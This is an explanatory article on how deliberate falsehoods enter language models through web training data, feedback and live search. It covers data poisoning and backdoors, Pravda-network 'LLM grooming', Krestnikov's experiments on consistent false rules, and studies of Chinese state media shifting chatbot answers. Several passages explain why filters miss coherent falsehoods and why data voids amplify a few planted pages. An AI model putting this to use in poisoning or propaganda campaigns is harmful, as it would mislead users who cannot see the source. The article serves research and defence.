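# How deliberate falsehoods affect what AI systems learn

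## How false text can reach an AI system

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. The models learn facts from trillions of words, most of them from the public web, and afterwards from examples and ratings that people supply. Anyone can publish a web page, and many users can rate a chatbot's answers, so a government or a prankster can try in several ways to make chatbots repeat a falsehood. Researchers call it *data poisoning* when someone places material in training data to change what a model learns. Besides teaching falsehoods, data poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

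How far a falsehood spreads depends on where it enters. False text in the training data, or false feedback on a model's answers, can change the model itself and therefore the answers that every later user receives. A false page that a chatbot looks up while answering affects that one answer but does not change the model.

### From web page to trained model

The large AI companies describe their training data only in outline. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources: the public internet, material from partner organisations, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. Anthropic gives a similar list for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 and adds synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The best evidence about the steps between collecting data and training a model comes from developers who publish everything. Ettinger,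 Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released a family of models with the training text and the code that prepared it. Commercial developers may well filter differently, but the sequence of steps is probably much the same.

Collection starts with a crawl, in which programs follow links from page to page and save copies of what they find. Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, is the usual starting point for open models. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 of its snapshots, containing 252.6 billion documents, and *FineWeb2* (2025), another open pipeline, started from almost 100. Companies also run their own crawlers, and Anthropic (2026) gives a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026 for Claude Opus 5. Crawling gives outsiders their broadest opportunity to introduce text, because a publisher generally needs nobody's approval to have a page copied. DFRLab's *Pravda in the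 pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda sites.

Software then strips the menus and layout code from each page, leaving the text. Next, filters discard most of the crawl. The Olmo team first removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. Further rules threw out documents that were too short, too long or repetitive, consisted largely of symbols, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. These rules cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. The team then removed exact copies (67% of what was left), near-copies that differed only in details such as headers or footers, and long passages that recurred across pages. That left 9.7 billion documents.

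In the last step before training, a small program called a quality classifier scores every document by how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Developers use the scores to decide how often each document appears in the training data. In one illustration from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. For good examples, they used chatbot conversations, some with real users, and answers from a collection of plain-language explanations. They used a sample of ordinary web text for bad examples.

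None of these steps checks whether a statement is true. The blocklist stops only addresses that somebody has already reported, and only for the kinds of abuse it covers. Removing duplicates protects against crude propaganda that floods the web with identical pages, but one copy of the false article stays in. The classifier judges how a page is written, so it can keep a false article in clear, explanatory prose and remove a true one in a clumsy style.

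Reference works make up too little of the training text to do much to offset false text by volume. The final Olmo 3 training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 76.1% come from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because Common Crawl also includes text from newspapers, universities and health agencies. Still, most of the text such a model is trained on comes from publishers that no editor has vetted.

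*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next token in this corpus, and the training process adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, after every batch of predictions. The Olmo team followed this with a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, chosen more carefully. About 5.9% of that smaller mix is question-and-answer material made from posts that outsiders wrote on the discussion site Reddit. These two stages produce a *base model*, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

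### Feedback and live search

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, ratings and tasks with checkable answers. One method, preference tuning, uses the ratings to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Most of the people who supply the examples and ratings are paid trainers. OpenAI also trains on feedback from employees, from testers who probe its models for weaknesses, and from users whose settings allow it. Anthropic's list of training data includes conversations that users submit as feedback or agree to share for training.

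In an early case, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours because hostile users had got it to post offensive messages (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*). Developers now usually collect feedback first and train on it later, which gives them time to inspect it. Several post-training methods also make models repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions less often, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). A false claim may therefore remain in a base model but seldom appear in the finished chatbot's answers.

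The third way false text can reach a chatbot is through *retrieval*, while the chatbot is in use. In many chatbots, the system now searches the web for documents that match the user's question, attaches them to the question, and has the model write an answer from them. This does not change the model's weights, so a false page stops affecting answers once it disappears from the search results.

*Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* (Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus, 2025) describes two tests of ChatGPT's model 4o. The first asked whether the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha were staged. With no live search reported, the model firmly rejected the claim. The second asked how well an American missile system worked in Ukraine. This time the model did search, and it cited a false account from a propaganda site. The tests show that a model can give a sound answer from its training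 and a false one from its search results, but two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

The routes are hard to tell apart from an AI system's answer alone. A link in the answer points to retrieval, but a false statement without a link could come from the training text or from feedback, or the model could have produced it without any false source. Falsehoods can also pass from one route to another. Freuden and colleagues note that chatbots that repeat propaganda add to the text on which later models train, so a false claim from one bad search result can end up in a training corpus.

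### Why prediction follows the text

Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next in the training text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a higher probability means a smaller penalty, whether or not the text is true.

The consequence is easy to work out for a single question. Suppose that a share *q* of the statements in the corpus give the true answer, that the rest all give the same false one, and that nothing in the surrounding text distinguishes the two. If the model assigns the true answer a probability *p*, its average penalty is

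−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Take *q* = 0.9. A model that gives the true answer a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.325 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives it 99% has a penalty of 0.470. The second model is more truthful and scores worse, so training pushes it back towards 90%.

A frequency-matching model gives the false answer at the same rate as the corpus does. The table shows this rate for a widely discussed question and an obscure one, before and after somebody publishes 17 false statements on each.

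| Question | True statements | False statements | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Well covered, 17 false statements added | 90 | 27 | 23% |
| Obscure | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Obscure, 17 false statements added | 3 | 17 | 85% |

The same effort that shifts answers to the first question by 13 percentage points makes the false answer the most likely one for the second. These figures assume that the chatbot draws its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can also set it to favour the likeliest answer. At the extreme, it always gives that answer, so it would always answer the well-covered question correctly and, after the additions, always answer the obscure one falsely.

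An obscure question of this kind falls in a *data void*, a topic on which so little reliable text exists that a few false pages dominate. Golebiewski and boyd (2018) introduced the term in *Data Voids* to describe search engine queries that have few or no good results. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots, applies the term to chatbots that search the web and use poor sources when good ones are missing. Based on the arithmetic above, data voids seem to matter for training text too.

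Real models can be less or more accurate than the frequency-matcher. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will produce some false statements even if its corpus contains no errors, because many facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, their result suggests that the model will answer at least a fifth of birthday questions incorrectly. A chatbot's wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Models can also do better than the frequency-matcher because they draw on the surrounding text and on related facts, which the calculation leaves out.

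### Error, slant and deliberate falsehood

Much of the false text on the web is honest error, as when a writer misremembers a date or trusts a bad source. A slanted article may contain only true sentences and still mislead, because the writer chose the facts that favour one side and left out the others. The writer of a deliberate falsehood knows that the claim is untrue, or does not care whether it is, and wants others to accept it. Journalists commonly call deliberate falsehoods *disinformation* and inadvertent ones *misinformation*, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) does.

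A frequency-matching model gives a lie and an honest mistake the same weight, but honest mistakes tend to differ from one another. In the earlier example of the obscure question, the corpus has 3 true statements and 17 false ones. If 17 people made 17 different mistakes, the true answer is still the most common, and a chatbot that favours the most likely answer gets the question right. If one source wrote all 17 to the same script, the false answer outnumbers the true one 17 to 3. False statements that follow one consistent rule or story are called *coherent falsehood*, and a deliberate source can produce as much of it as its resources allow.

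A source that spreads falsehoods deliberately can also choose its topics and target questions on which little reliable text exists, which honest errors don't do except by chance. It can adapt when defenders detect it. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (American Sunlight Project, 2025), the report that introduced the term *LLM grooming*, describes how the Pravda network opened a site aimed at Syria soon after the Assad government fell, copied single articles across dozens of addresses, and moved to new addresses as investigators exposed the old ones. A blocklist for such a network is therefore always somewhat out of date.

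LLM grooming means publishing propaganda online so that language models will learn it or retrieve it. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, calls it similar to data poisoning but more covert, while *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats it as one form of data poisoning. Including both learning and retrieval in the definition is useful because a propagandist who floods the web may not care which one works. But it can lead readers to mistake a propaganda link in a chatbot's search results for evidence that the model has learned the propaganda. The definition also depends on the publisher's intent, which outside investigators can usually only infer.

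### Truth-tracking

The outcome of a campaign to spread a falsehood may depend on more than how often the false and true claims appear in the training data. A model builds up a *world model*, which is what it has learned about the facts of the world and how they fit together, rather than storing each statement separately. For example, a false date for a battle fits poorly with the dates of the treaty that followed and of the general's death. If a model has learned those connections, the true date may be easier for it to predict.

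False statements also tend to appear together. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, examined a collection of news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event really took place. About 2% of the mentions concerned events that certainly had not, and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, since ordinary news is not propaganda, but it suggests that a model that picks up signs of an unreliable page can predict the rest of that page better, and need not carry its claims over to other contexts. However, in the simplified model the paper uses to explain the effect, the "true" answer is by construction the one that appears most often. Where most of the text on a question is false, the same mechanism would presumably mark the falsehood as true.

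*Truth-tracking* is the tendency of a model's answers to follow what is true rather than what is often said. On well-covered questions, the true answer is usually also the common one, so a correct answer reveals little about which the model follows. The two can be told apart only on questions where the common answer is false, or where true and false answers are equally common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) therefore uses as its baseline a model that simply matches how often each answer appears, and counts only what goes beyond that baseline as a preference for truth. It is still unclear when the tendency towards truth is strong enough to outweigh a source that chooses its topic and repeats a single story.

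## Whether training on true and false text favours the truth

Krestnikov tested whether a model trained equally often on a true and a false answer comes to favour the true one. The experiments used small models with no prior training and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. In the main experiment, the training text contained 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

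Some of the training texts contain random errors. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a random slip might turn the answer into 2x + 11. In other training texts, a single false rule produces all the errors in problems of one type. The wrong solutions might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 in this problem.

Krestnikov started from an idea in data compression. A program that predicts text well can also store it compactly, because predictable text needs only a short code. The rules of algebra are brief and generate any number of correct answers, while random errors follow no rule and have to be stored one by one. Correct answers should therefore be easier to learn than random errors, but a consistent false rule should be as easy to learn as the true one, because it is about as brief. The paper's first version, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*,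 proposed that models favour the truth when falsehoods are harder to compress. Krestnikov's later tests did not confirm this explanation.

### Measuring a preference for truth

The first version relied on a pairwise test, which compares the correct solution to a problem with one wrong solution. The model passes if it gives the correct one the higher probability, but it can do this without any preference for truth. Suppose that each problem has *N* equally common wrong answers. A frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/*N*. With five wrong answers, each gets 0.1, so the model passes every comparison.

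The revised version compares the correct answer with all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong 1) + … + P(wrong *N*)].

Frequency matching now gives a share of 50% however many errors are possible, so a share clearly above 50% indicates a preference for the correct answer. A share below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot do the arithmetic will also score low.

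The results depend heavily on the measure used. Against random errors, models with 86 million parameters (weights) passed the pairwise test 87.4% of the time, but the correct answer's share was only 59.0%. In a second corpus, where each problem appears with either a correct or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4%. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus when measured by the correct answer's share.

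The preference also persisted when errors outnumbered correct answers. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that simply matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer 20%, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36.1%. Part of that gap may come from differences in answer length, since it shrank from 16 to 11 percentage points when Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length.

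### Consistent and predictable errors

The main consistent false rules removed the preference for the correct answer. On the second corpus, the correct answer's share was 50.1% for models with 86 million parameters. When the false rule was more common than the true one, the models followed the false rule. The smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters, preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when they made up 80%. The pairwise test is fair here because each false rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

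Krestnikov found the same in ordinary prose, after replacing names, places and other details in Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of pairs.

The one exception was a false rule that Krestnikov built differently, using a single stored constant. With this rule, the correct answer had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. The paper does not establish which property of the rule made the difference. A model can therefore favour a consistent falsehood as much as the truth, but it does not always do so.

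If compression explained the results, the preference for truth should grow as the false system takes longer to describe. Krestnikov tested this by increasing the number of constants in the false rule from 1 to 64, but the correct answer's share did not rise, and ended at 51.3%. In another test, the errors came from up to ten false rules, randomly assigned to problems. As the number of rules grew from one to ten, the smallest models' pass rate on the pairwise test rose from about 47% to 88%, which had looked like strong support for compression. But the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description.

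Whether the model could predict which wrong answer would appear did seem to matter. In a further set of multiplication problems, each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. One digit in the problem determined the offset, so the model could learn the pattern. Krestnikov compared these errors with random errors and with a single false rule, in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The table gives the correct answer's share.

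| Source of the wrong answers | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Offset set by a visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The last row supports only a limited conclusion. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still almost twice as likely as the specific wrong answer that the digit pointed to. The figures imply that roughly a third of the probability went to other wrong answers, which suggests that the models may just have been less sure of their multiplication. The training texts also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic. It is safer to conclude that the truth has a modest advantage over errors the model cannot predict, and that this advantage disappears when the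 errors follow a pattern it can learn.

One researcher did all of this work, mostly on formal mathematics. Models above a billion parameters had only two training runs for most conditions, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Experiments that implant false beliefs in larger models are a better guide to commercial systems.

### When the most common answer wins

A modest advantage in probability can produce a large difference in a chatbot's answers. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models always write the most likely continuation, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a consistent false rule. As in the earlier example of 17 different mistakes, the correct answer can be the most likely one even when its probability is below 50%.

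In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, and simulated sources that each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 such sources answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it drew answers in proportion to their probabilities, it did about as well as a single source. An earlier paper, *Transcendence* (2024), compares favouring the most likely answer to taking a majority vote among the sources.

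Random noise in ordinary text has a similar effect. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained a small language model on web text and added errors until half of the tokens it had to predict were random. Its average penalty on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they describe as a modest increase. Frequency matching accounts for nearly all of the increase, because a model that reserves half its probability for noise halves the probability of every genuine token, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the penalty. The model had apparently learned the genuine patterns almost as well as it did without the added errors, and had also learned that half the text was noise.

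A majority vote gives no protection when the sources share an error. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a paper on errors in data collected from scientific papers, gives the example of a wrong value that spreads through a chain of citations. Once most sources repeat it, no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth, so researchers need physical knowledge or information about where the value came from.

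A model can still learn the right answers if well-informed sources write more about a subject than badly informed ones. In another of Abreu and colleagues' experiments, each source knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about what it knew, and the model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough sources. Honest writers often behave like this. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. Propagandists instead publish most on the subjects where their claims are false. The model would then have to infer how reliable each source is, rather than rely on how much it writes.

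### What is true and what sounds true

Ravfogel and colleagues also calculated how much a model gains from recognising unreliable text in a simplified world where each passage is either wholly true or filled with random falsehoods. If half the passages are false, knowing which kind it is reading saves the model one bit on the next fact. If only 1% are false, the average saving is about 0.08 bits, so the incentive to learn the distinction is weak.

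Even a model that learns to separate true from false may rely on how plausible a statement sounds. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this on Olmo 3 models saved at different points during pretraining. They first showed each model a list of obviously true and obviously false claims, labelled as such, including the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. A model could match these labels by judging either truth or plausibility, since the true claims also sound true and the false ones sound false. The researchers then asked about claims for which the two judgements would differ, such as the true but unlikely-sounding claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and the false claim that frogs are reptiles, which may sound right.

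During training, the models alternated between judging the new claims by their truth and judging them by their plausibility, with no steady improvement. Apertus, another open family of models, did the same. A separate arithmetic test shows most clearly how large such swings can be. The answers to its example questions ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model could either continue the sequence or do the sums. The model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

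Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and deeper ways of solving a problem compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which one prevails. They could make the model settle on either approach in the arithmetic test by choosing what it trained on next, but they did not try this for truth. Larger models relied on shallow patterns less often across their tests, but this advantage disappeared among models that had used the same amount of computation.

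These results concern pretraining and may not hold after post-training. The test measures which rule a model picks up from a list of examples, so a model that fails it may still have learned the facts about Mercury. The findings are still a reason for caution in judging whether a model can tell true claims from false ones, because it can appear to do so on obvious claims and then fail on common misconceptions.

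### A limit on malicious errors

The experiments so far leave out an opponent who chooses where to place the false statements. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), worked out a limit that applies to every learning method, however much data or computing power it has. In their model, a learner receives examples with labels, such as statements marked true or false. Most are honest examples drawn at random, but a share *b* comes from an opponent who knows the truth and can choose any example and any label. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error rate below *e* only if

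*b* < *e*/(1 + *e*).

The corrupted share must be less than about 9.1% for an error rate below 10%, and less than about 0.99% for an error rate below 1%.

The simplest version of the argument compares two possible worlds that differ only in the answer to one question. A share *e* of the honest examples are about this question, and the opponent makes all the false examples about it too. Honest examples about the question then make up (1 − *b*)*e* of the data, and false ones make up *b*. These amounts are equal when *b* = *e*/(1 + *e*). The data then look the same in both worlds, so the learner can only guess which world it is in.

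Random errors are much less damaging than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many learning methods can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random, as long as the error rate stays below one half. The correct label is then still the more common one on every question. An opponent can leave almost every question alone and make the correct and incorrect labels equally common on a single one.

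A learner can reduce the damage by hedging. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that a learner allowed to answer with probabilities can achieve half the error of one that must commit to a fixed answer. Hedging lowers the average error, but on a contested question it can mean giving each answer a 50% chance, which is little help to someone who needs the truth.

The error rate *e* is an average over everything the learner is tested on, so it can be low even when the learner fails completely on a rare topic. For example, a corpus of a billion statements might include 1,000 about a little-known medicine, all of them true. If somebody adds 1,000 matching false statements, true and false are tied on that medicine, although only about one statement in a million in the whole corpus is false. If they add 10,000 instead, a model that follows the majority gets every question about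 the medicine wrong, but its overall accuracy can still be 99.9999% when the test questions cover topics in the same proportions as the original corpus.

The limit describes a worst case. The proof needs two possible worlds that differ only on the contested question, which is hard to imagine for a fact connected to as many others as the date of a major battle. Krestnikov found some evidence that such connections help models favour the truth. When the mathematics problems included added steps to check the answers produced by a consistent false rule, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the 86-million-parameter models in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov ran only the pairwise test on these problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

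## Chinese state media in training data

In Krestnikov's experiments, small models generally lost their preference for the truth when the errors followed one consistent rule. A government that controls its country's press can publish consistent text on a far larger scale, and the most detailed evidence of the effects of such text concerns China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses six studies to trace Chinese state-coordinated media from the web into training data and then into chatbots' answers. *State-coordinated media* is news that a government writes or selects, whether or not it carries a label.

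Chinese state media reports can be slanted without being false, so the studies measure how favourably a model describes China's leaders and institutions, not how many of its statements are wrong.

### State text in an open corpus

Because AI companies do not publish their training data, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text that includes 189.5 million Chinese-language documents. They compared these documents with scripted news, whose wording comes from China's Publicity Department, and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official study app of the Chinese Communist Party.

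*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, explains the method. The researchers broke each document into sequences of five words and calculated how far these overlapped with the sequences in each state article. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the measure (called cosine similarity) is

similarity = *k* / √(*m* × *n*),

where *k* is the number of sequences the two texts share, and *m* and *n* are the numbers of sequences in each. A document counted as a match at 0.2 or above. Two articles of equal length reach that level if they share a fifth of their sequences. A short passage copied word for word also reaches it, provided the original is no more than 25 times as long. Overlap of this kind rarely happens by chance, but it shows only that the wording is the same. A page that quoted an official speech at length in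 order to attack it would match too.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for those mentioning plenums, the meetings of the party's Central Committee. An average over the whole corpus doesn't show how much of the text on a particular subject comes from one source, as with the little-known medicine earlier.

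The corpus also contains about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio gives a sense of scale but is a poor guide to the balance of opinion, because Wikipedia makes up only about 0.04% of the Chinese documents and many other sites also carry independent writing about China.

Only about 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web They Learn From*. The state's wording had spread through reposts and ordinary web pages before the crawlers collected it. A developer who blocked all the known sites would miss about seven in eight matching documents. The block would also remove a lot of unrelated text, because government sites alone supply about 1.65% of the Chinese documents, while the matching pages on government and news sites together make up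 only about 0.2%.

Companies could have removed such text before training, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in finished models. They gave each model the first halves of 1,000 distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media and 1,000 from general Chinese web text, then compared its continuations with the real endings, allowing small differences in wording. The five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, and completed the general phrases no more often. The state wording probably appeared repeatedly in their training data. However, the test does not measure how much state text that data contained, and official Chinese is full of stock expressions, so a model could complete some phrases just by having learned the style.

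### Adding scripted news to a model's training

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They chose it because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. They trained one version on scripted news, another on state-controlled news that was not scripted, and a third on ordinary Chinese text from CulturaX.

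The experiment would be hard to interpret without the last two versions. A model trained on little Chinese may answer Chinese questions differently after training on any additional Chinese text. The version trained on ordinary text shows how much of the change comes from learning more of the language and from the general content of Chinese websites. Other state news resembles the scripted articles in ownership and type of writing, so a difference between the version trained on it and the version trained on scripted articles suggests that the script itself has an effect.

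After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the baseline in almost 80% of comparisons when asked in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. If the articles had no effect, the figure would have been 50%. It measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the project's website, shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted news having the largest effect and ordinary Chinese text the smallest. Some of the rise above 50% would therefore have happened without any scripted news.

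Ordinary Chinese text also reflects state influence. The CulturaX sample presumably contained some of the matching documents, and censors had removed criticism from much of the web it came from, so the comparison may understate the state's influence. But people may also write more favourably about their own country without any pressure, and the experiment cannot separate that tendency from state influence.

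The researchers also asked the model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The baseline answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democracy and used the party's own term, "people's democracy". A reader of a party newspaper can see who is making this claim, but a chatbot user gets it without a source. Waight and colleagues call this laundering because it "severs information and opinion from their source" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). Much of this happens before training, when other websites repost the state's wording without its origin.

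The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers warn that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. They also trained their model only on scripted news in this last stage, whereas in CulturaX such text is mixed with sixty times as much other Chinese writing. The result shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed those of ChatGPT or Claude.

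### The same question in two languages

The added training also affected answers in other languages, especially those with similar scripts, such as Japanese, but the effect was weaker in English than in Chinese. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English. Comparing the same model's answers in both languages helps control for the company's general attitude to China, which affects both.

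Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. For questions about other subjects, the result was no different from chance, so answers to questions in Chinese do not sound more positive in general.

For a wider comparison, the researchers used AI models as judges. Osmonbekov reports that the answer to the Chinese question won 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. GPT-4o and Claude Opus each judged their own company's models, which is a weakness, although the AI judges' result for GPT-3.5 is close to the human judges' result. Real users' questions to chatbots produced the same tendency.

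In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries, using 6,051 questions. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. This matters because a government can shape most of the text in a language only if most of the people writing in it live under that government's control, which is not the case for Spanish or English. Models gave more favourable answers in the national language than in English where the press was less free, but the language made little difference where the press was free.

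This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages have little text online, for instance, and a model may write blander answers in a language it had little training in. But weakness in the language would not explain the result for China, since models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

### The rerun on newer models

Companies had retired most of the tested models by the time the article appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the audits on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI that were current that spring. Across 38 countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable when the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). *Model Audit*, the page with the Chinese results, reports that all nine models tested still described Chinese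 leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, already gave answers strongly favourable to China in English, so its answer to the Chinese question won only 59% of the time. The *Cross-Model Audit*, which compared models with one another in the same language, found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. A gap between languages can therefore reveal a slant, but the absence of a gap does not rule one out.

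The newer models also completed many more of the state-media phrases. *Memorization Evidence* links this to their size, since larger models generally memorise more text of every kind. The researchers also changed the test by telling the new models to continue the text without commenting on it and allowing answers four times as long, which gives more chances of a match. The increase is therefore not evidence that the newer training data contain more state media. As before, models completed state phrases at least as often as general ones.

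The rerun also affects the comparison between countries by leaving out questions that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study judged refusals like any other answer. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so for some models the results describe only the questions they answered.

### Larger shares in smaller languages

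Chinese is one of the largest languages on the web, so even a huge volume of state media is a small part of the total. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in 114 languages in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. They searched FineWeb and FineWeb2, two open collections made for pretraining, for the web addresses of known outlets and extracted 118 million state media articles.

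Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the total share can be misleading. The table separates the outlets they class as controlled. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
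| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media made up 1.0% of the Russian pages and only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. A model may therefore have learned a much larger share of its Uyghur or Khmer than of its Chinese from government outlets, with fewer other sources to balance them. Li and colleagues did not test whether models give more slanted answers in Uyghur or Khmer.

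The Uyghur figure includes articles from media controlled by any government, so it does not measure Chinese propaganda specifically. Li and colleagues class the US Agency for Global Media as government-controlled, following a reclassification in 2025. Its outlets include Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur and is critical of Beijing.

The 0.2% for Chinese is also much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different collections and definitions, but much of the gap is probably because searching by address finds articles only on the outlet's own site, while searching by wording also finds copies elsewhere. The shares in the table may be too low for the same reason.

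In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01% of all English pages. Controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, and state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often. This blocking leaves controlled outlets with a larger share of the news that models can learn from.

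State media can also affect answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country a disputed territory belongs to, and supplied state media articles with the question. The articles shifted the answers towards the publishing country's claims. Articles in English, which were aimed at foreign readers, had the strongest effect. In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) found that AI search systems are more likely to cite a country's state-controlled outlets when the question is in that country's language. If a chatbot that searches the web answers differently in different languages, the difference may therefore come from its sources as well as its training.

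### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues acknowledge in Good Authority that none of their six studies proves the claim alone. The corpus search shows that the text is available, the phrase test shows that commercial models were probably trained on it, and the Llama experiment shows that training on it can change a model's answers. The audits find the expected pattern in commercial models. The direct test would be to remove the state media from a commercial model's training data and train it again, but nobody outside the companies can do that.

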